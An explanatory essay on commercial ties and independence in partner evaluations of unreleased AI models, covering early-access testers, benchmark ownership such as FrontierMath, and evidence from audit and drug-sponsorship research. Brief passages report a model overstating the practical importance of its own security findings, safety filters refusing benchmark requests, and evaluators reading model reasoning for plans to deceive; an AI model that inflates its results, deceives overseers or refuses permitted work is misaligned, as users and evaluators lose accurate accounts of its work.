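# Independence and reporting quality in partner evaluations of unreleased AI models

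## How outside firms come to test unreleased models

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), usually give some outsiders early access, which lets them use a new model before the public can. Some look for dangers, such as whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many others are businesses that already build products on the developer's models and want to know whether the new one does their work better. A number of them publish their findings on or near launch day.

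In a partner evaluation, an outside firm with a commercial tie to the developer gets early access to a model, tests it and publishes the results. A commercial tie is any relationship in which the firm's money, access or publicity depends on the developer. A legal software company that resells a model has one, and so does a ranking site that needs the next model early to publish on release day. Readers have reason to ask how such a firm got the model and what it did with it, though the tie doesn't make a result wrong.

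### From checkpoint to launch day

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the one they give to outside testers may differ from the one they release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9, 2026, two weeks before the launch. The dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled from public documents with Claude's help. The other tests on the list lasted from a few days to several weeks.

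The fullest description of how customers come to test unreleased models comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) follows four companies in the days before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026: Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers; bolt.new and Lovable, whose users build apps by describing them; and Shopify, the online-shop platform. They received pre-production versions of the model and had only those days to find out what it did well, where it failed, and whether they could offer it to their own users as soon as Anthropic launched it.

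Bolt.new's staff opened a Slack channel for the test and held back their first impressions to avoid biasing one another. They ran automated tests of build quality, bug fixing, code understanding and visual design, and manually tried to make the model fail. At Harvey, experienced lawyers tried the model on legal tasks while researchers ran the company's own legal test. Shopify's engineers ran the model in planning loops they had already built around Claude. Lovable's engineers ran structured tests and also set aside time for "vibe checks", building apps with the model to get a sense of where it was stronger.

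These tests produced different kinds of evidence. Harvey's produced a percentage, while Bolt.new's produced, among other things, an account of a bug. The previous model had failed on a faulty chart in five or more attempts. Opus 4.6 diagnosed the problem on its first attempt, finding that eight searches of the sales software HubSpot fired at once and that further queries bypassed the project's rate limit. The problem came from real work, but it is a single case, and one that makes a good story.

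Anthropic writes that the customers' assessments "directly shape the version of the model Anthropic ultimately ships". Paulo Arruda, an engineer at Shopify, says, "We're not just passive testers — we're partners in development." This is a sensible way to build a product, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. If the feedback changes the model, the version that earned the score is not quite the one on sale, and Anthropic doesn't say how much they differ. Anthropic also says that some feedback was unfavourable but gives no example.

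Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). (A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards at release.) With the next model, GPT-5.6, early access became a public stage of the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated June 26, announces a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. The US government had asked for this arrangement, and OpenAI told it who was taking part. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI's view that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". OpenAI set the public release for July 9. During the thirteen days in between, people outside the group had to rely on OpenAI and its partners for information about what the model could do.

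### Who the outsiders are

Customers who build products on the model are probably the largest group of outside testers, and early access gives them a head start. Harvey (2026) announced Opus 4.6 in its own product on February 5, the day Anthropic released it, and told its clients that they were "once again among the first to benefit". Bolt.new runs its own tests on every new model before giving users access. Its *7 things Opus 4.7 does better than 4.6* (2026) reports gains of up to about 10% on app-building but doesn't give the number of tasks. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, is also one of these customers.

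The developer gets bug reports from real work, finished products on the market on launch day, and praise it can publish. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, contains more than twenty remarks from early-access customers. Its main results include two of those customers' own tests, CursorBench and Zapier AutomationBench.

Companies that sell benchmarks or rankings have a different reason to test models early, because their comparisons are most valuable at launch, when demand is highest. Artificial Analysis, which compares models from all the large developers, says it "worked with Anthropic" to test Opus 4.6 before launch. Some of these companies also sell to the developers they rank. Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* includes both a table of scores on legal work and an offer that "Mercor can help" AI labs train models for such tasks.

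Developers commission paid contractors to test their models, mostly for safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Some contractors run tests they choose themselves, for example on hacking ability. Subject experts try the model on problems from their field and score how much it would help a novice. Others review the developer's methods. OpenAI had retrained copies of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outsiders to check those experiments because few organisations could have repeated them, and it changed the procedure in response. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result.

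Some outside evaluators decline payment, which makes it harder to distinguish contractors from non-profit evaluators. METR, the best known of the non-profits, measures how long a task an AI system can complete by itself. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology. These evaluators sometimes need more access than a customer has, and OpenAI has given some of them versions with fewer safeguards or let them read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which might reveal a plan to deceive.

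Government institutes make up the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both tested Opus 4.6 before its release, but such access depends on the developers' consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities in August. The White House had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

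An older terminology classifies testers by their interest in the result. The first party is the product's maker, such as Anthropic when it tests Claude. A second party is a customer or other interested user, such as Harvey when it tests the Claude model it is about to offer to law firms. A third party is independent of both, as a government laboratory would be if it neither sold nor bought the product. AI companies use "third party" more broadly. OpenAI applies it to all its outside assessors, whether or not they accept payment from the company.

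### One score, from the test to the headline

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Harvey's benchmark, BigLaw Bench, consists of legal tasks that Harvey grades against criteria written by experts. One task asks the model to separate statements that are not hearsay under US evidence law from hearsay that a court will admit anyway. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that early models muddled the two groups or swapped them.

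Harvey ran Opus 4.6 on this benchmark during early access and got 90.2%, with full marks on 40% of the tasks. In its launch-day post it called this "the highest score yet for the Claude family of models". Four days later Harvey put GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 all at 90%, apparently in round numbers, so a record among Claude models is little evidence of a lead over OpenAI or Google. Harvey also complained that Opus 4.6 tended to pad its answers with needless context when it was unsure.

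Anthropic gave its early-access partners' remarks a section of the launch page, ahead of its own benchmark table. On February 9 it published a longer account of the testing, which again included the 90.2% score, now described as the first above 90% for an Anthropic model. The account also included the 40% rate of full marks and a Harvey lawyer's impression that the output felt "smart and analytical", but it did not mention the padding.

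The technology site ZDNET also reported the number. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic says Opus 4.6 supports a 1M context window in beta*, a digest entry for ZDNET's story, gives the score and keeps the limit to Claude models but omits Harvey's name. Readers there would probably assume that Anthropic had measured the score, when Harvey, a customer, had measured it on its own test. The successive accounts all gave the correct number, but they left out first the weakness and then the tester's name.

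Artificial Analysis's result took a similar route. The company ran Opus 4.6 on GDPval-AA, a set of 220 office tasks built on data from OpenAI, which at least means that Anthropic's rival had chosen the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gives the model 1606 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess that turns the outcomes of paired comparisons into one number per player. On the usual form of that scale, a lead of *d* points implies a win rate of

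1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic's model scored 1,606 on GDPval-AA, nearly 150 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is equivalent to winning about 70% of direct comparisons. It also reported that the model cost more to run than any other it had tested on GDPval-AA. Anthropic's launch page gave the lead as "around 144 Elo points", but its text left out the finding about cost. IT Pro listed the 1,606 among the model's "industry-leading scores".

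### What a score depends on

A pass rate is the share of tasks that a model completes, and whoever writes the scoring rule decides what counts as completing one. BigLaw Bench gives partial credit, while Harvey's later Legal Agent Benchmark is "all-pass", meaning that a model fails a task unless it meets every criterion. Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% on BigLaw Bench but, according to Harvey, 4.2% on the Legal Agent Benchmark. The later benchmark's tasks are also longer, so the scoring rule explains only part of the gap, but either score alone would give a misleading picture of the model.

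To Harvey's credit, it often publishes both. In May 2026, Harvey (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 scored 91.1% on BigLaw Bench and 10.4% on the agent benchmark. Two months later, Harvey (2026) reported an all-pass score of 11.7% for Opus 5 and noted that the model could match its predecessor with 26% fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Harvey's comment on Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5 includes the 26% figure but not the 11.7% score.

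Security firms often report a miss rate instead of a pass rate. The miss rate is the share of known targets that a system fails to find. If engineers hide 20 flaws in a program and the model finds 17, its pass rate is 85% and its miss rate is 15%.

The harness is the software around the model in a test: its prompts, tools, memory and the loop that keeps it running. A score depends on both the model and the harness. Anthropic reported on its June 2026 launch page for Claude Fable 5 that earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with harnesses that supplied extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it with little more than a view of the screen. When Artificial Analysis ran its own version of Harvey's agent benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 7.5%, compared with the 10.4% Harvey had found. The two tests may have differed in harness, settings and choice of tasks, so both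 figures could be correct.

Scores also depend on the budget, which is the limit on a test run in actions, tokens, time or money. Allowing more attempts per task increases the budget, and a headline could use the score from either one attempt or several. *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored just under 30% on a Mercor benchmark of professional work with one attempt per task, and 45% on average with several.

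### Why readers rely on partner reports

On launch day, there is often little to read about a model besides the developer's own claims. The day before GPT-5.6's general release, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) drew on praise from early reviewers, while X users were still arguing about what the model could do. Even a firm with early access may not finish testing by launch. When Opus 4.6 came out, Artificial Analysis had its GDPval-AA result ready but was still running the benchmarks that make up its main index.

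Testers who start after a model's launch can take a while to produce a clear score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards got in their way. A request that set off a safety filter got a refusal, and each tester had to decide whether to count that as a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis, which had tested before the launch, could already report that the older model had been used on roughly 8% of its tasks. Claude Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted, was never released publicly, so testers without special access could not examine it.

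The better reason to read partners' evaluations is that partners test models on their own work. A public benchmark has to use tasks that its makers can share and score, and few companies will share their production code. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had carried out a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, which Stripe thought would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Outsiders cannot repeat that test because the code belongs to Stripe.

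Specialists also notice failures that a general test would not cover. Harvey's early testers thought Opus 4.8 was strong on core legal analysis but weaker with ambiguity. They thought it did not do enough to point out judgment calls to the user or flag passages for human review. Harvey published that criticism on the day it began offering the model to clients.

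## What independence means and which ties threaten it

Harvey published its testers' complaints about Opus 4.8, which is some evidence that the testers formed their own judgements. But Harvey was still a customer reviewing something it was about to sell. Accountants are familiar with this situation, and they treat honest judgement and a trustworthy position as separate requirements.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind, or independence in fact, if they reach their conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. They have independence in appearance if they avoid circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that their integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

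The second requirement, independence in appearance, is judged from the view of an imagined informed outsider, who understands the work and weighs every relevant fact that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know. A firm therefore can't meet it through public relations or by hiding a tie. Appearance is also easier to check than independence in fact, because contracts, shareholdings and invitations leave records, while a tester's state of mind can't be observed.

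IESBA wrote its code for accountants, and the code doesn't bind companies that test AI models. Its definitions still apply well enough if the evaluator takes the auditor's place and the developer takes the client's.

### The five threats

IESBA sorts threats to independence into five categories. A self-interest threat exists when a financial or other interest could improperly influence the evaluator. Ownership is the clearest example. RunSybil, a startup whose AI agents hack company software to find its weaknesses, raised $40 million in March 2026. Its investors include the Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and the venture firm Menlo Ventures, according to *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire* (Goldman, 2026). If RunSybil published a comparison of Claude with its rivals, readers would want to know about that investment. Free use of a model can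 also create such an interest. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic set aside $100 million of model credits for members of Project Glasswing, the organisations it chose to use its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview.

Self-review means judging work that you or your colleagues did earlier. Shopify gave Anthropic feedback on Opus 4.6 before release, so if Shopify then rated the finished model, it would partly be rating its own advice.

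An advocacy threat arises when someone promotes a client's position so far that their objectivity suffers. On April 23, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the security-testing firm XBOW published a post about the model, *GPT-5.5* (Waisman and de Moor, 2026). Waisman and de Moor reported from early access that the model performed at a similar level to Mythos Preview in offensive security, which means finding weaknesses by attacking. But they spent most of the post arguing that OpenAI was right to open its model to everyone and that Anthropic was running a "private club". They may be right, and they support their view with a serious argument from the history of how security researchers share flaws. Still, readers get the test result from people who are also defending OpenAI's decision to release the model.

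Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the evaluator too sympathetic. Harvey has had early access to Claude models for several releases. That history helps because testers who know how the last model failed will know where to look in the next one, but it also gives them colleagues at Anthropic whom they would rather not disappoint.

Intimidation covers both real and perceived pressure on the evaluator, so a firm's worry about whether it will get the next model early is enough, even if the developer makes no threat. Contract terms can have a similar effect. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested eleven AI systems on office work, including one hosted by a company whose public terms prohibit benchmarking. They published the model's score but withheld the host's name, and they concede that outsiders can't reproduce that row of their results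 even in principle.

None of these threats proves that an evaluator is biased. IESBA requires accountants to judge whether a threat is at an acceptable level, considering the combined effect if there are several. If it isn't, they must remove the interest that causes it, apply safeguards that effectively reduce it, or turn the work down. Most partner evaluators can't remove the interest without giving up the business that makes their tests worth reading, so their realistic options are to apply safeguards or turn the work down. Good intentions aren't a safeguard, because IESBA also counts unconscious bias, such as the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits an existing belief.

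### XBOW and its two developers

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, in which AI agents attack a customer's live website to find weaknesses before criminals do. The agents run on other companies' models. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) published XBOW's findings on Mythos Preview on May 12, about two months after Anthropic invited the firm to help assess the model. OpenAI gave XBOW early access to GPT-5.5. In the April post, Waisman and de Moor wrote, "We're partnering with OpenAI", and promised that customers could run XBOW's assessments on GPT-5.5 as soon as OpenAI opened the model's API. XBOW therefore has commercial ties to two rival developers.

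XBOW was also raising money. On March 18, at about the time Anthropic's invitation came, it announced $120 million of new investment at a valuation of more than $1 billion (XBOW, 2026). Chowdhry (2026), in *XBOW*, reported a further $35 million on May 7, five days before the Mythos findings appeared, some of it from investors who are also customers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the new investors Chowdhry names. Raising money isn't a tie to a developer, but it does make favourable attention more valuable.

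In an April post, Waisman and de Moor complained that only "a small elite circle" could use Mythos Preview, but they didn't mention that Anthropic had invited XBOW into it some weeks earlier. The omission may have been innocent, because Ziegler wrote in May that XBOW could "finally share" its findings, which suggests that the firm had not been free to discuss them in April. Even so, the post's readers lacked a fact that bore directly on its argument and that IESBA's informed outsider would have had.

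Ziegler criticised the model in his own report, as one would expect from a tester with independence of mind. He found its judgement mixed, wrote that it tends to overstate how much its findings matter in practice, and concluded that on cost it was not the best choice on XBOW's benchmarks.

The same report makes a case for XBOW's product. Ziegler calls a model "a brain without a body" and writes that tests on live sites need both. He found that removing access to the live site hurt results more than removing the source code, and remarked that live-site access is "the XBOW value proposition". The report ends by inviting readers to ask for a demo. In XBOW's defence, Ziegler openly acknowledges that the finding matches what the company sells. Every flaw in that benchmark can also be found from the code alone, which should have made losing the source code hurt more.

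XBOW's independence depends on the question being asked. The firm has good reason to be accurate about which model works better, because it has to choose and pay for the models its own agents use. But it has very little independence on whether companies need something like XBOW to get full value from a model, because it sells such a product.

SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* didn't make this distinction and introduced the findings as "Independent benchmarking". The article relayed XBOW's criticisms of the model fairly, including the one about cost, and described XBOW as an offensive security firm. It didn't mention Anthropic's invitation or that XBOW runs its product on such models.

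By June 9 an article on the evaluation had also appeared on the security news site BleepingComputer. It is unclear whether XBOW paid for it. OffSeq's *XBOW tests Anthropic's Mythos Preview for offensive security*, a machine-written summary in a database of security threats, links to the article and gives its length but has no sponsor's label. An automatic copy could easily have dropped a label that was on the original, so its absence isn't evidence either way.

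### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. The problems were new and unpublished, so they could not have been in any model's training data. In December 2024 OpenAI presented its model o3 with a FrontierMath score of a little over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that the public did not know this until the day of the o3 presentation.

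According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch may test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

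The contract also barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the benchmark's announcement in November 2024 but didn't receive it until the o3 announcement was approaching. It then acknowledged the partnership but didn't explain who owned the problems or could see the answers until after complaints.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this. After one of Epoch's contractors complained online, Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologised and said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. But by Epoch's own account, the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI, but not why some mathematicians were never told they had such a sponsor. Any of them who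 would have refused to work for an AI company lost the chance to do so.

The dispute was over OpenAI owning the benchmark used to test its own model, not over whether Epoch had skewed a score, since OpenAI had presented the o3 result itself. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI should disclose how far it had trained on the materials, directly or indirectly. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use them for training. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, went further and wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all. Nobody produced evidence to the contrary, but outsiders had no way to check, and a verbal agreement is a weak safeguard. An agreement not to train on the problems also doesn't stop a developer from running the benchmark on many trial versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score.

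The 50 problems with withheld solutions are a better safeguard because they don't depend on anyone keeping a promise. They let Epoch test o3 and its rivals against answers that no developer has. OpenAI does have the questions, though, and could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch AI has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. In the same statement, it named Nat Friedman as the funder of the benchmark's pilot and disclosed that its commercial tie to OpenAI had grown, because OpenAI had commissioned a further set of even harder problems.

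### Selling to the companies on the ranking

Epoch took money from one developer for one benchmark, but some companies that publish rankings, such as Mercor and Scale AI, have selling to AI developers as their main business. Scale AI supplies training data and runs the SEAL leaderboards, which use secret test questions. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating their models.

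Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them. But a company that sells training data to a developer and also ranks that developer's models has a reason to choose questions that favor its customer, and outsiders who can't see the questions couldn't tell if it did.

Bansal and Maini think results could be biased even if everyone acts in good faith. The experts who write a company's training data have their own ideas of a good answer. A model trained on their work will pick up those ideas, and if the same experts later grade it, they'll see answers much like their own.

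To test this, the researchers invented two data companies, using GPT-4o in place of the first company's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the second's. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (model A) and another on Claude's (model B), and had both respond to 805 new queries. GPT-4o and Claude each judged every pair of responses.

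GPT-4o preferred model A 407 times and model B 396 times, close to an even split. Claude preferred model A only 314 times and model B 489 times. Bansal and Maini measure the bias of a judge towards the model that learned from it as

100 × (votes from its own judge − votes from the other judge) / (votes from both judges).

This gives 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. On the Elo scale, model A scores 1003 with GPT-4o as judge and 959 with Claude. That 44-point difference, for the same answers, is larger than some of the leads companies advertise.

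The two percentages are one piece of evidence, because both come from the same gap of 93 votes. Each judge cast 803 votes, so when the judge changes, model B loses whatever votes model A gains. The formula measures how much the judges disagree but can't show which of them is closer to the truth. If GPT-4o's near-even split were the fair result, all of the bias would be Claude's. The experiment also uses language models in place of human experts. It makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't measure it at any real company, and Bansal and Maini note that they don't see the effect in the actual SEAL rankings.

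They want different organisations to handle training and evaluation. Short of that, they suggest internal barriers like those between a bank's divisions, and a "Financial Incentive Statement" in which evaluators would declare their ties. The paper's first page lists Maini's own connection to the data business, through DatologyAI.

### A non-profit that needs the next model

An evaluator that turns down payment, such as METR, avoids the most obvious threat to its independence, and as a non-profit it has no product to promote. But IESBA's definition of self-interest covers "a financial or other interest", and access is an interest because an organisation that exists to study unreleased models has little to do without them. Reports that even the UK's government institute would lose access to new models make the concern plausible.

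A non-profit that depends on a developer for access may choose the softer wording when it is unsure how to phrase a harsh finding, because it will want to evaluate the next model too. But such a group has little besides its reputation for candour, and one soft report that later looked foolish could harm it more than losing an invitation would. It is hard to tell from outside which concern has more influence.

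Readers may also first see the evaluator's findings in the developer's words. Anthropic's release documents for Mythos Preview included findings by Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) came out on April 7, and the next day Anthropic corrected its account of those findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Anthropic listed the correction openly, and there's no sign of pressure on Eleos, but for a day the developer's account of an outside evaluation of its own model was outdated.

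### Whether serving rivals cancels the bias

Evaluators with several customers can reply that their interests should balance out, because flattering one developer would annoy the others. XBOW, for example, works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Artificial Analysis compares models from all the large developers.

The reply is partly right, because a firm that can run its product on either of two models has no obvious reason to favor one and loses money if it picks the worse one. XBOW's claim that GPT-5.5 is often a better buy than Mythos Preview is easier to believe because XBOW can offer customers both.

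But the balance applies only among developers who are customers. Bansal and Maini warn that smaller companies without the money to influence evaluators could lose out. A data company with five large clients might treat all five equally and still write questions that suit the clients' models better than a university's model.

Rivals also benefit from good news about new models, and so do the firms that test them. A launch brings an evaluator readers, and a report of a major advance attracts more of them than a report of little change. XBOW's two posts fit this pattern, since each model got its strongest praise in the post devoted to it. In April, on GPT-5.5's launch day, XBOW put OpenAI's model at a similar level to Mythos Preview. In May, Ziegler called Mythos Preview "a significant step up over all existing models, regardless of provider" on XBOW's web benchmark. Both statements can be true,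 since they may rest on different measures, and Ziegler adds that Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is smaller than its lead over Opus 4.6.

Working with more developers doesn't reduce an evaluator's interest in its own product, and may strengthen it. Ziegler concludes that Mythos Preview needs the right harness and should be one of several models a security team uses, and says XBOW keeps a range of models for this reason. This may be sound advice, but it's also what a company selling a harness that works with several models would hope to find.

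### What disclosure can fix

Epoch responded to its troubles with disclosure, which Bansal and Maini also recommend. A paper by Stenstrom and two colleagues shows how far disclosure can go. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. Their paper, finished in September 2026, ranks eleven systems from other companies, some of which compete with Iterate.ai, on 128 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, software tools and databases.

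The authors' statement of interests begins by naming their employer and what it sells. Iterate.ai funded the study, including the full $245.99 cost of running the models. No developer or hosting company supplied credits, discounts, free use or early access. The authors didn't consult or notify any of the companies whose systems they tested, or give them a chance to reply before publication. They tested no Iterate products. They also disclose that they used OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT to help with the code and the manuscript, which may matter to readers because three of the eleven systems tested are OpenAI's.

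More unusually, the authors admit that the statement can't repair the conflict and that it can't be "mitigated by design". Leaving Iterate's products out of the ranking doesn't remove the conflict, they argue, because they originally built the test as an internal check on Iterate's own systems, so it reflects one vendor's view of office work. They had also used up the reserve of unseen tasks that could have checked some of their conclusions, and an Iterate employee controlled that reserve. The tasks remain secret, and they accept that this makes it impossible for readers to refute the scores. As a partial remedy, they published the testing procedure so that anyone who distrusts the scores can apply it to other tasks.

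A statement like this gives ordinary readers more of what IESBA's informed outsider would know, so they can look harder at the conclusions in which the evaluator had a stake. Disclosure beforehand also lets contributors refuse to take part, as some FrontierMath authors might have done had they known.

Disclosure doesn't change the incentive. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer gains just as much from a good score after disclosing the shares. Readers also can't tell from a disclosure how much to discount a result. Someone who knows that Iterate.ai sells competing systems still can't work out whether a score of 80 is right or should have been 75. They would need access to the test or a second test by someone else.

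Even so, many partner evaluations could improve with little effort by copying the form. Ziegler says that Anthropic invited XBOW and gave it early access to the model. He doesn't say who paid for the testing or whether Anthropic saw the report before publication, though two sentences would have covered both.

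## Whether commercial ties change results

To measure how much a commercial tie changes a score, researchers need either a second measurement by someone without the tie or a way to assign the tie to some evaluators and not others. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments on auditors, and medical researchers have compared studies by funding source. There is much less evidence on AI.

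### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the factory's emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so a reputation for leniency brings in work. Under the rules, an audit firm may serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can bar firms that file false reports.

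Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They chose about half of 473 factories at random, randomly assigned each of these an auditor, and paid the auditor a flat fee from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had matched the re-checks. The other factories continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

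Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system, where auditors did not know their readings might be checked. Those auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 56% were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Some auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000.

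The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so it didn't come from attracting more honest firms. The factories responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

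Factories were chosen at random for the new system, so the study can show that the system changed reporting. It can't show which part was responsible, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-checks were introduced together. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

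A partner evaluator has less reason to invent numbers than a Gujarat auditor had. The auditor was selling the report itself to a customer who needed a pass. Harvey and XBOW sell other things, and their own customers will notice if a model they praised turns out to be poor. But the developer chooses the tester and can choose a different one next time, and the tester knows that outsiders can rarely repeat its measurements. Some reformers want to stop developers from choosing their own testers in AI too. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, call for separating who pays from who evaluates.

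### Studies paid for by drug companies

Ties can also affect a study in which every number is correct. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, brought together 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by their source of funding. Its main measure is the risk ratio, which here means

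(share of industry-sponsored studies with a favourable outcome) / (share of other studies with a favourable outcome).

A ratio of 1 would mean that sponsorship made no difference. For results on whether the product worked, the ratio was 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. For the studies' overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship affected those results.

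By the usual checks, the sponsored studies were done at least as well as the others. The reviewers found no difference in how studies randomised patients, how well they followed them up or whether they left out planned outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader using a standard checklist of methods would therefore have missed whatever made the sponsored studies' results more favourable.

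Some or all of the better results in sponsored studies could come from selection rather than bias, because sponsors were not assigned at random and companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect a product to work. The review also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often than other studies' did (a ratio of 0.83). Selection explains this finding less well, because having a good drug is no reason to describe the data less accurately.

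Medical Xpress (2017) reports the reviewers' view that a sponsor can influence a study through how it frames the question, designs and conducts the trial, analyses the data, selects results to report and puts "spin" on the conclusions. For example, a company could test its drug against too low a dose of a rival drug and still report the outcome accurately.

A second Cochrane review looked at systematic reviews, which gather and summarise all the studies on a treatment. Reviews with financial conflicts of interest reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as reviews without them (a ratio of 1.98, from seven studies). But the two studies that compared the reviews' results found no evidence of a difference. Two studies are limited evidence, but the pattern suggests that researchers with conflicts of interest can draw more favourable conclusions from similar results.

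Firms that test AI models have at least as much freedom in designing and reporting their tests as a drug company has with its trials. A partner evaluator usually picks the tasks, the scoring rule and the budget, and then decides which number to headline. If sponsorship influences AI evaluations as it seems to influence medical research, checking whether the published scores are correct will miss much of its effect.

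### Bias that evaluators don't notice

Commercial ties can change results without the sponsor putting pressure on anyone. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They call their account "moral seduction theory".

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five made-up cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. They told half of the auditors that the company being audited had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors "hired" by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

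The auditors had no real client and nothing to gain. They also had reason to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Still, the effect is modest. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment also can't show which group was closer to the right answer, because the investor's auditors may have been too strict.

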